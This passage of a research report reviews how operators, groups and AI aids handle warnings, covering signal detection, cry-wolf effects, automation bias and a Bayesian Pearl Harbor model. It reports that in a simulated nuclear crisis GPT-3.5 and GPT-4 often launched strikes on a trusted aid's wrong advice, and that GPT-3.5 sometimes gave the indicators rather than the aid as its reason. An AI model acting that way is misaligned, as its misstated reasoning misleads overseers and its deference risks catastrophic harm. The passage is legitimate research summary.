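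For simplicity, the model assumes bell curves of equal width, cases that are independent over time, and a yes/no decision. It also assumes that the person and the organisation agree on how bad each error is, which would not be true of an officer whose superiors punish needless evacuations more than late ones. And it assumes that an alarm does not change how well the person can tell threats from noise. Papastavrou and Lehto, whom Meyer and Kuchar cite, found signs that it does, perhaps because people look more carefully after an alarm. The model also leaves out effort. An alarm that does not improve accuracy may still be worth having if it saves someone from watching a screen all night.

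The least realistic assumption is probably that the person's errors are unrelated to the alarm's. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that the two often receive correlated information, which makes the calculated benefits too high. If the person and the alarm are equally sensitive and share full readings, a standard extension of the formula multiplies the d′ of either one by √(2 / (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their errors. With a d′ of 1 each, together they reach 1.41 if r is 0, 1.15 if r is 0.5 and 1.05 if r is 0.8. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) points out that one of the two sources would be redundant if the correlation were perfect. A forecaster who only rereads the flood software's gauge is nearly redundant. People who don't notice the overlap will also tend to move their thresholds too far, because they count the same evidence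 twice.

### How people use a good alarm

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments, 113 participants saw images made of random blue and orange dots, split about 52 to 48, and judged which colour was more common. In some blocks of trials, a computer aid gave its judgement first. The researchers told participants, correctly, that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and after every trial told them whether their own answer was correct. The aid's errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, as the model requires.

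The aid clearly improved participants' accuracy, from about 84 per cent when they worked alone to about 90 per cent, but they would have reached 93 per cent by copying its answer every time. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.69 below what the best use of a yes/no aid would have achieved. In one of the experiments, participants gained or lost points for each answer, but this made no clear difference.

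A simple explanation for the results is that participants moved their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Another explanation fitted the data equally well. It assumes that each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that this share ranges from none to all across people. Bartlett and McCarley considered this less plausible because it would mean that people had no common tendency.

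Two studies by other researchers, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), found similarly inefficient use of aids. The face-matching study notes the same pattern in visual search, target detection and estimating numbers. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people paired with a machine were also much less efficient than people paired with each other. This suggests that people can combine two opinions fairly well but do it badly when one comes from a machine.

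Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people also give worthless alarms too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar review two studies of a simulated production task in which participants kept responding to a warning light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. People seem to distinguish too little between good and bad alarms. But these were laboratory tasks with little at stake, and a trained duty officer might do better.

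### Graded alarms and access to the evidence

One possible remedy is an alarm with several levels, often called a likelihood alarm. If the detector in the base-rate example sorted its 1,100 or so alarms by strength, it could mark about 70 as urgent, and 60 of these would be true. The other 35 true alarms would be among the remaining 1,000 or so. An operator could then respond immediately to the urgent alarms and check the rest, instead of treating every alarm as having the same 8.7 per cent chance of being true.

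Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded alarm in 1988. Participants performed a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. Among later studies, Bartlett and McCarley list several in which people did better with graded alarms than with yes/no alarms, and others that did not find this benefit.

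In three experiments, participants gained about as much from an aid that gave only its choice of colour as from one that gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Compared with working alone, their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with numbers and by 0.55 in the one without. An ideal user would have gained about another 0.3 from the numbers, but participants seem to have ignored them. A later study, *No effect of cue format on automation dependence* (2019), concluded that changing how an aid presents its output is unlikely to make people much more efficient at using it.

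The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Participants in the dot experiments had one image and unlimited time to judge it, so the number was useful only for weighing the aid's evidence against their own. People monitoring several things at once can also use an alarm's level to decide what to look at first, which is much easier than weighing evidence. Most control rooms are more like this than like the dot experiments.

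More alarm levels are not necessarily better. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) note that in earlier research, three-level alarms outperformed yes/no alarms with a low threshold because people responded differently to the levels and became better at separating true alerts from false ones. But Zirk and colleagues warn that a fourth level might lead people to simplify the task by treating some levels alike.

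Another remedy is to give operators the underlying data so that they can check an alarm. In the two-detector model, a person with no evidence of their own has a d′ of zero and can only pass the alarm on or block it. But checking takes time. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey write that when alarms are often false, operators commonly either ignore them, which harms safety, or cross-check every one, which reduces productivity. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey say that information for validating alarms helps to counter the habit of ignoring them, and they studied people who had both this information and a graded alarm. Graded alarms and underlying data complement each other because the alarm's level can show which checks are most urgent.

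### Experiments with people and AI

A much larger body of research compares people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

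The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent.

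Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation comes from the two-detector model, in which people who move their thresholds too little lose almost nothing when the machine is the weaker partner but lose a lot when it is the stronger one. Both explanations could be true, and the review can't distinguish between them. The bird result also shows a limitation of the model, which assumes that each partner's skill is the same in every case. If a person and a machine are good at different kinds of case, and the person knows which kinds each handles better, they can gain more than the formulas suggest.

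The average loss came mostly from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which is the kind of work that matters in warning. In those tasks g was −0.27, while in tasks where people created something it was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. But results varied widely, and few of the experiments resembled an emergency. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

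*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. A typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback about the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the review included feedback. Combinations did somewhat better in those studies, but the evidence was tentative. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.3 with it, although the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. No study had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

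Feedback alone is evidently not enough, since participants in the dot experiments received it after every trial and still did worse than their aid. Feedback is also scarce in real warning work, where an operator watching for a rare event may see hundreds of false alarms and never learn what a true one looks like.

The original finding has held up in newer research on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The review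 excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to an analyst using a language model than to an operator with an ordinary alarm.

Combining a person and an alarm may be reasonable when nobody knows which is better, even if the combination performs somewhat worse than the better one would alone. An experimenter can find out which is better by testing both, but nobody can do that for a surprise attack, so neither review implies that organisations should use only the better one.

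### Letting a rule combine them

If people weigh machine output badly, a statistical rule can be used to combine their judgement with the machine's. Berger and colleagues point out that combining independent human and AI judgements this way has a well-documented record of outperforming either one alone. The person has to record their judgement before seeing the machine's, or the two are no longer independent.

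A rule can also divide the cases between them, with the software deciding those where its evidence is strong and a person deciding the rest. Suppose the software has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, threats are as common as harmless cases, and both kinds of error are equally serious. The software is wrong 16 per cent of the time and the person 31 per cent, so the software should pass on any case where its own chance of error is above 31 per cent. These make up about 19 per cent of all cases, and the software would get roughly 40 per cent of them wrong. If the person decides them, the overall error rate falls from 16 to about 14 per cent. This is slightly better than the result when the same person reviews every case with a yes/no alarm, and it takes about a fifth of the work.

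There is little direct evidence about how well such rules work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists when to accept an AI recommendation automatically, and when to require human review, among the questions that designers of a joint scientific system must settle. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from conclusive. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour did better than others, but that comparison was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement.

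The rule must also account for how much harm each kind of error would do. If a miss would be catastrophic, the software should pass on a case even when it rates a threat as very unlikely, which could leave the person with far more than a fifth of the cases. The person must also be reasonably accurate on the cases they receive. In the example, they are as accurate on these as on any others, but an image too blurred for the software may be too blurred for them as well. Finally, the rule works only if the software has low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it is highly confident that an unfamiliar kind of attack is harmless, the person who might have recognised the attack will never see the case.

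## How operators respond to alarms

The calculations for a person working with an alarm assume that the person notices and considers every alarm. In a control room, operators may respond late, ignore the alarm, or obey it without looking at anything else. Many also have other work, which every alarm interrupts.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

People can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which is called compliance, and by holding back when it is silent, which is called reliance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, trace the distinction to Meyer, who argued that false alarms mainly damage compliance and misses mainly damage reliance. Operators who keep finding nothing wrong after an alarm stop hurrying to answer it, while those who keep finding faults that the alarm missed go back to watching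 the instruments.

When events are rare, experience will lower an operator's compliance and raise their reliance. In the earlier example, with one real event in 1,000 cases, only 8.7 per cent of alarms were true, but the detector was right 99.995 per cent of the times it stayed silent. Operators of such a system will probably learn to doubt its alarms and trust its silence. They will then be poorly prepared for the few events it misses.

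In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested how the mix of false alarms and misses affects pilots. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small display for aircraft that would pass too close. They had an alert that made ten false alarms and ten misses in a run of 80 aircraft. Another twelve pilots had an alert with a lower threshold, which made 16 false alarms and only four misses.

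The second group's flying error was about 11 per cent lower, which makes sense if they took silence to mean there was no conflict and spent less time checking the traffic. In some conditions they also took about a second longer to respond to a conflict. Both results fit the theory, but with simple yes/no alerts the second group's response times suggested more compliance as well as more reliance, which does not fit. They were also far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, although the two alerts were almost equally sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to become obvious, but they could not fully explain the difference.

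False alarms may do more damage than the theory predicts. In a 2007 flying experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, two versions of an aid were each right 60 per cent of the time. One caught every event but gave false alarms in 80 per cent of harmless cases, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 80 per cent of events. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated that performance on both measures used was more than two standard deviations worse with the first version than with no aid. The second version had no statistically clear effect on either measure. Manzey and colleagues count this experiment among several in which false alarms harmed reliance as well as compliance. One possible reason is that false alarms are obvious to everyone and so lower people's opinion of the whole system, whereas misses may go unnoticed.

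### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of response that follows repeated false alarms. Much of the research goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes laboratory experiments in which participants received three successive warnings of an electric shock over three minutes. In some experiments, they could act to protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. In the chapter *It's Now or Never*, Breznitz notes that most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. People who decide that early are probably relying on their existing opinion of the warnings, so past false alarms influence them a lot. An opponent could exploit this by staging a few false alarms before a real attack.

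Later experiments measured how the share of false alarms affects people's responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and others found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when 39 per cent or more of alarms were true, but became clearly slower when only 25 per cent were. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tested 138 students with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used the same three levels in a 1995 paper and found that most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. Only about 10 per cent answered all of the mostly true alarms or none of the mostly false ones.

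Probability matching means responding to the same share of alarms as are true, and it is a poor strategy. Suppose 80 per cent of alarms are true and the operator cannot tell which. Responding to every alarm is right 80 per cent of the time, but responding to a random 80 per cent of them is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The loss can be much greater when a miss is worse than a false alarm. If 25 of every 100 alarms are true and ignoring a true one is ten times as bad as answering a false one, the operator should answer them all, which does 75 units of harm, one for each false alarm. An operator who answers a random quarter of them will ignore about 19 true alarms and answer about 19 false ones, doing about 206 units of harm.

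Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. In the first, participants had no way to check an alarm, and when half the alarms or fewer were true, most people left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, although checking took time away from another task. The effect stayed small in the third experiment, which made checking more laborious, but in the fourth, extra work from another task affected the result.

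People seem willing to put up with many false alarms if they can find out which ones are false and have time to do so. But the participants were in a laboratory for only a short time, while a control-room operator may have to keep checking false alarms for years.

### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how accurate an aid has to be before it helps. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. They scored 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better with the aid, significantly worse, or neither, and fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases in which it was right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77 per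 cent.

Designers should not treat 70 per cent as a firm limit. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using the size of each effect instead of a simple score. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they did not properly compare an aid with no aid, and added three others. The crossover was 65 per cent, but the confidence interval was now 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, the analysis would show no crossover.

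Operators can ignore a poor aid, so it can make them perform worse than they would without it only if they give its advice too much weight or it takes up their attention. The point at which an aid becomes worse than none might therefore be different for a more skilled or less busy operator.

Reliability is also a misleading measure for rare events. If one case in 1,000 is real, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was well above 65 per cent if they counted each pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a success, and well below 65 per cent if they did not.

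### What air traffic controllers did

Air traffic control is a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because controllers receive many alerts and recordings show what they did. The FAA commissioned *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The study examined 607 alerts about aircraft getting too close to each other and 178 about aircraft flying too low.

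Controllers left many of these alerts unanswered. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, they did not respond to 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of altitude warnings. At facilities that handle aircraft near airports, the figures were 44 and 61 per cent. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. In 67 per cent of the conflicts that controllers did respond to, they had acted before the alert sounded.

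Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which were correct by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. A controller who has already turned an aircraft has good reason to ignore the alert that follows. A low response rate can therefore reflect skill as well as distrust, and counting responses does not separate the two. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), by the same researchers, points out that controllers sometimes wait for more information before acting on an alert, which would look like a slow response in a simple analysis.

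A better test is whether controllers still respond to true alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, checked radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. The researchers concluded that there seemed to be no cry-wolf effect. They too found that controllers often acted before the alert.

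This is reassuring, but five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and more than half of these alerts were true. The share of false alerts can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) looked at 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in upper airspace in West Africa. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false, nearly one a day, leaving two that may have been real. If false alerts sound the same as the system's other warnings, controllers may begin to disregard those as well, according to the paper.

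The American controllers probably coped because they were already watching the aircraft and could judge for themselves which alerts mattered, much like the laboratory participants who could check alarms. An officer who sees only a missile alarm has nothing to check it against, so the air-traffic results are weak evidence of how that officer would respond after years of false alarms.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

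If operators cannot trust an alarm to sound when it should, they have to watch for the event themselves, which people do badly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews and similar teams, describes British airmen who watched radar screens for signs of German submarines during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in the Second World War. The airmen were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more submarines as their watch went on.

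In a laboratory study that the Royal Air Force requested from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, accuracy on a monitoring task fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

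In many of these experiments, observers raised their threshold for reporting a signal, perhaps because they gradually learned how rare signals were. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from noise, did not fall. A higher threshold is a sensible response to a low base rate, but it is dangerous if a miss would be catastrophic. Sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those where faint signals appear among fast-moving events or observers have to hold information in memory. A rest break may help someone whose sensitivity has dropped, but it will not necessarily help someone who is alert and has concluded that there is nothing to detect.

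When signals are rarer, observers detect a smaller share of them and respond more slowly. Automation can take over the monitoring, but a person then has to monitor the automation, and its failures may be even rarer than the signals.

An operator who hardly ever intervenes also gets little practice. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every two years and has never faced a real attack. An operator who serves for three years will handle one or two alarms, all of them false. If a real one comes, they will have to recognise a situation they have never seen, using skills they have hardly used, and work out what the software has been doing. The case may also be unusually hard, because the software handles the easy ones. Better automation produces fewer false alarms, which leaves operators with even less practice.

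People also have less reason to check a system after a long run of correct output. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after such a run. They distinguish complacency, in which people don't notice that the automation has failed to give advice, from automation bias, in which they follow wrong advice. A missile-warning crew is complacent if it overlooks an attack because its screen is blank. It shows automation bias if it reports an attack because the software indicates one, despite clear signs that the software is wrong.

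### A nuclear crisis with a mistaken adviser

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in simulated nuclear crises. Its 113 participants read about five fictional confrontations between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to look at 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they found out whether North Korea had launched.

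One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the experimenter controlled their content. The assessments seemed reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other, one was obviously wrong, rating a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the aid gave a 67 per cent chance of an attack and recommended a strike. The table shows how many participants launched a strike. The last column gives the number of people, calculated from the percentages and the total of 113.

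| Group | Launched a strike | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI aid | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI aid that had seemed reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI aid that had made an obvious mistake | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Participants whose aid had seemed reliable also gave higher estimates of the danger, though they had little reason to. The aid based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that they could read themselves, so it added no independent evidence. Its record was also short, and an adviser that is right four times out of four could, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true accuracy as low as 47 per cent.

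The groups were small, so the true difference between having a trusted aid and having none could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested what they did when the aid was wrong. No group received the same advice from a human expert. People may defer to any confident adviser, in which case the problem is not specific to machines.

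Real decision-makers might be more careful, because the stakes would be real and senior officials may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under much more stress, might have thousands of indicators instead of 25, and could have years of good experience with the software instead of four practice cases. It is hard to say which influences would be stronger.

In the thesis, two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also did the task ten times each in every condition. Without the aid, neither launched a strike in the fifth crisis. With an aid that had seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the aid as a reason and instead described the indicators as alarming. These models are out of date, but the result is a reason to test whether a second AI system would catch the first one's mistakes before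 relying on it as a check.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, the US Patriot air and missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though, as Chatham House points out, human operators were in the loop.

The outcome of these shootdowns does not by itself establish that automation bias caused them, though researchers often cite them as examples of it. A crew might fire because it trusts a wrong identification despite evidence against it, because it has no time to check, or because it has no independent way to identify the aircraft. Training in scepticism could help with the first problem but would do little for the other two, which call for an earlier warning or another source of identification. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it also has a strong reason to fire on weak evidence, since its members could die if they hold fire.

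In the nuclear experiment, almost a third of the participants with a trusted aid launched, although they had nearly two minutes and readable evidence that the aid was wrong. A crew with less time or less evidence could make the same mistake without any bias. Before an inquiry blames a crew's trust in the machine, it needs to establish what the crew could see and how much time they had.

### Remedies for the individual operator

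The thesis experiment gives some support for training people on the machine's mistakes. Participants who had seen the aid fail once launched about as rarely as those who had no aid. But the aid was wrong in the only case that tested this, so even blanket distrust would have looked like good judgement, and the same participants might have ignored a correct warning. A fair test would include cases where the aid is right but the evidence people can read for themselves is weak, and would measure how often they follow wrong warnings and how often they ignore correct ones.

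Practice cases should therefore include both true and false alarms, chosen to show what kinds of mistake the software makes, so that operators learn when to doubt it. Training that only lowers their trust would move them from automation bias towards the cry-wolf effect.

Showing operators the machine's uncertainty has had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe gave their pilots a three-level alert in some sessions, with a middle level for near-conflicts. The extra level did not help them detect conflicts more accurately. In the first group, flying error was about 7 per cent higher than with a yes/no alert, and in both groups the three-level alert had some drawbacks when the flying task was hard. Similarly, people in the dot experiments made no use of the numbers that an aid gave them. Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend graded alerts for air traffic control that become more conspicuous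 as the danger grows.

Another remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's output. They then have to look at the evidence, and supervisors can see afterwards whether the output changed their minds. American air traffic controllers often work this way without being required to, since they usually act on a conflict before the alert. Their good record supports the remedy only indirectly, because controllers differ from other operators in many ways. Recording a judgement doesn't stop someone from abandoning it as soon as the machine's output differs. It also takes time, so it suits an epidemiologist better than a missile-defence crew, and it is pointless for an operator who has no evidence except the alarm.

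The evidence for giving operators a way to check alarms is stronger. Manzey and colleagues found a large effect, which persisted when checking took more effort. Other tasks did affect the result, so an organisation that adds a checking screen should also make sure that someone has time to use it.

Reducing useless alerts helps with both the interruptions and the distrust. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest a snooze function that lets a controller silence an alert about a situation already under control and brings the alert back if the situation changes. This is safer than switching the alert off, because a controller who has misjudged the situation gets another warning.

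*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained with frequent signals later did better at vigilance tasks, even when signals had become rare. Exercises could provide these signals, along with the practice and feedback that real events are too rare to give. Practice signals in a working system need clear labels to prevent another false alarm like the American one of 1979.

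## How groups interpret ambiguous warnings

Governments usually give signs that a state may be preparing for war to groups of analysts, in the hope that several people will make fewer mistakes than one. Unlike labelled practice signals, these signs have no known right answer at the time.

A group can interpret an ambiguous warning better than one person can because its members have separate evidence, such as a diplomat's conversation and a satellite image. They may also think of different explanations for the same evidence, and they can challenge each other's reasoning. A group has few of these advantages if everyone has read the same reports and defers to the same senior officer.

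### How many independent judgements a group has

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judgements is:

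n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten analysts whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent analysts. Adding ninety more like them would raise the figure only to 1.98, and no number of analysts could raise it above 2, which is 1 divided by the correlation. If the correlation were 0.2, the original ten would count as 3.6.

Experts often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, lists studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The experts' errors may be less closely correlated than these figures, because opinions also agree when everyone is right. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts depends most on how closely the clues they use are related to each other. They also cite Hogarth (1978), who found that a group may gain more from adding a member who thinks differently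 than from adding the most accurate person available.

A machine score that everyone reads first gives them all the same clue. Suppose ten analysts and a machine all make independent errors with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1. If each analyst averages their own estimate with the machine's, the correlation between any two analysts' errors rises from 0 to 0.5.

| How the group works | Typical error of one analyst | Typical error of the group's average |
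|---|---|---|
| Ten separate estimates, no machine | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Everyone reads the machine's score first | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Ten separate estimates, with the machine's score added as an eleventh | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Reading the machine's score first makes the group less accurate, even though it makes each analyst more accurate. The group could easily miss this, because every member's record improves and their closer agreement looks like confirmation. If the machine were much more accurate than any analyst, reading its score first could still improve the group's average, but adding the score at the end, with a weight that matches its accuracy, would do at least as well.

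### Noise, disbelief and shared accounts

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the best-known account of how a group can miss a warning. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack in 1941, but that these were buried in much more noise. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards because readers who know about the attack can tell which reports mattered. Some of the noise was also accurate. Japan was preparing to advance into South-East Asia, and evidence of that drew attention away from Hawaii.

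In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argues that major failures of attack warning result mainly from leaders' psychology, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. His book *Surprise Attack* gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Germany.

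The two accounts call for different remedies. Better filtering of reports might help analysts find a signal in noise, but it would not have helped Stalin much. A reform can also prevent one failure and encourage its opposite. Betts notes that in 1973 Israeli officials disregarded signs of an Egyptian and Syrian attack because the signs contradicted finished assessments that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision-makers gave too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis.

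Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, studied how groups settle on an account of events, a process he called sensemaking. People act, see what happens and agree on a plausible story, which then affects what they notice next. In his best-known case, firefighters parachuted into Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949 expecting a fire they could easily control. When the fire moved towards them, their foreman lit a second fire and told them to lie down in the burnt patch it left. The order made no sense to them, so they ran. Thirteen men died, while the foreman survived by lying in the burnt patch.

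A group needs a shared account of the situation to act together, but that account can lead it to explain away contrary evidence. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, writes that Israeli intelligence had ample evidence of the 1973 attack but gave it less weight than a preconception. According to Betts, the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. The chief of staff had taken the danger in May seriously, and when no attack came, he lost credibility with his colleagues. Because of this cry-wolf effect, he could not persuade them in October, when he was right.

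*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the same two attacks to argue against plans that rely on an unambiguous warning. Leaders who expect one have a reason to wait whenever a sign is ambiguous. The alternative is to decide how much evidence would justify each response, as with the alarm thresholds discussed earlier.

### A model of the days before Pearl Harbor

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied that idea to the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its model follows Japan's main aircraft carrier force and updates the probabilities every half-day.

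The model starts with the orders the carriers might have been given. There are six possible targets, including Manila Bay in the Philippines and Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, and for each target the fleet is either hurrying there or free to delay. Given the breakdown of talks with Japan in late November and a report that two task forces were forming, the probability is 85.5 per cent for Manila Bay and 9.5 per cent for Oahu.

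The crisis states are the fleet's possible positions. Blum and Paté-Cornell divided the relevant part of the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles. Every half-day the fleet stays put or moves to a neighbouring triangle, most probably one closer to its target. The attack begins when the fleet comes within striking range.

On 26 November, American radio intercepts indicated that the carriers were still in southern Japan. The listening stations then heard nothing more from them, and the model treats this silence as the signal. It assigns each possible position a likelihood, which is the probability of hearing nothing if the fleet is there and at least one of two stations is working. The likelihood is 0.8 in Japanese home waters and on the open ocean, 0.5 near a target, and 0.2 near China or the Japanese-controlled Pacific islands, where American analysts expected plenty of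 radio traffic.

Bayes' theorem combines these likelihoods with the earlier probabilities. Each half-day of silence multiplies the odds of the open ocean over the Japanese-held islands by nearly four. The silence also makes an immediate attack on Manila Bay less probable, because a fleet hurrying there would soon be close to its target. But silence is equally likely in port and on the open ocean, so it does not change the odds between a fleet at anchor and one on its way to Hawaii. On 1 December the US Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were in home waters.

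The warning rule compares the expected harm of issuing each kind of alert now with the expected harm of waiting for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the harm from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the harm from an alert at 0.00001. At those values, an alert's expected benefit equals its harm if it has one chance in 100,000 of preventing the loss. Forces on Oahu need two days' notice to respond. The model also discounts future harm by 1.5 per cent a day because American commanders wanted to postpone war until reinforcements reached the Philippines. This discount gives the analyst a small reason to wait.

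With these figures, the model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. The size of the possible loss justified the alert, though even on 6 December the model gave only a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack there in the following week. Manila Bay remained the more probable target, so an analyst who reported only the most likely target would not have mentioned Hawaii.

This demonstrates the method but is not evidence that it would have worked in 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed these losses, so the researchers chose the weights themselves, knowing where Japan had attacked. They also assume that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. Because they treat the losses from an alert as so small, the rule would probably recommend alerts in many other tense weeks, and they do not test how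 often it would do so when no attack followed.

The example also needed about 14,000 probability assessments, though simple rules generated most of them. A more serious limitation is that the model can warn only of crises somebody has already imagined. If nobody lists Oahu as a target, its probability starts at zero, and Bayes' theorem keeps it there however long the silence lasts. Blum and Paté-Cornell deliberately kept one such gap from 1941 by modelling only the carriers and allowing them a single target, although Japan's navy proved able to attack several places at once.

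The model has a single analyst and leaves the problem of reconciling several analysts' views to others. Other people could add a target to the list or dispute the 9.5 per cent figure, though they would not improve the arithmetic.

### Ways of organising the discussion

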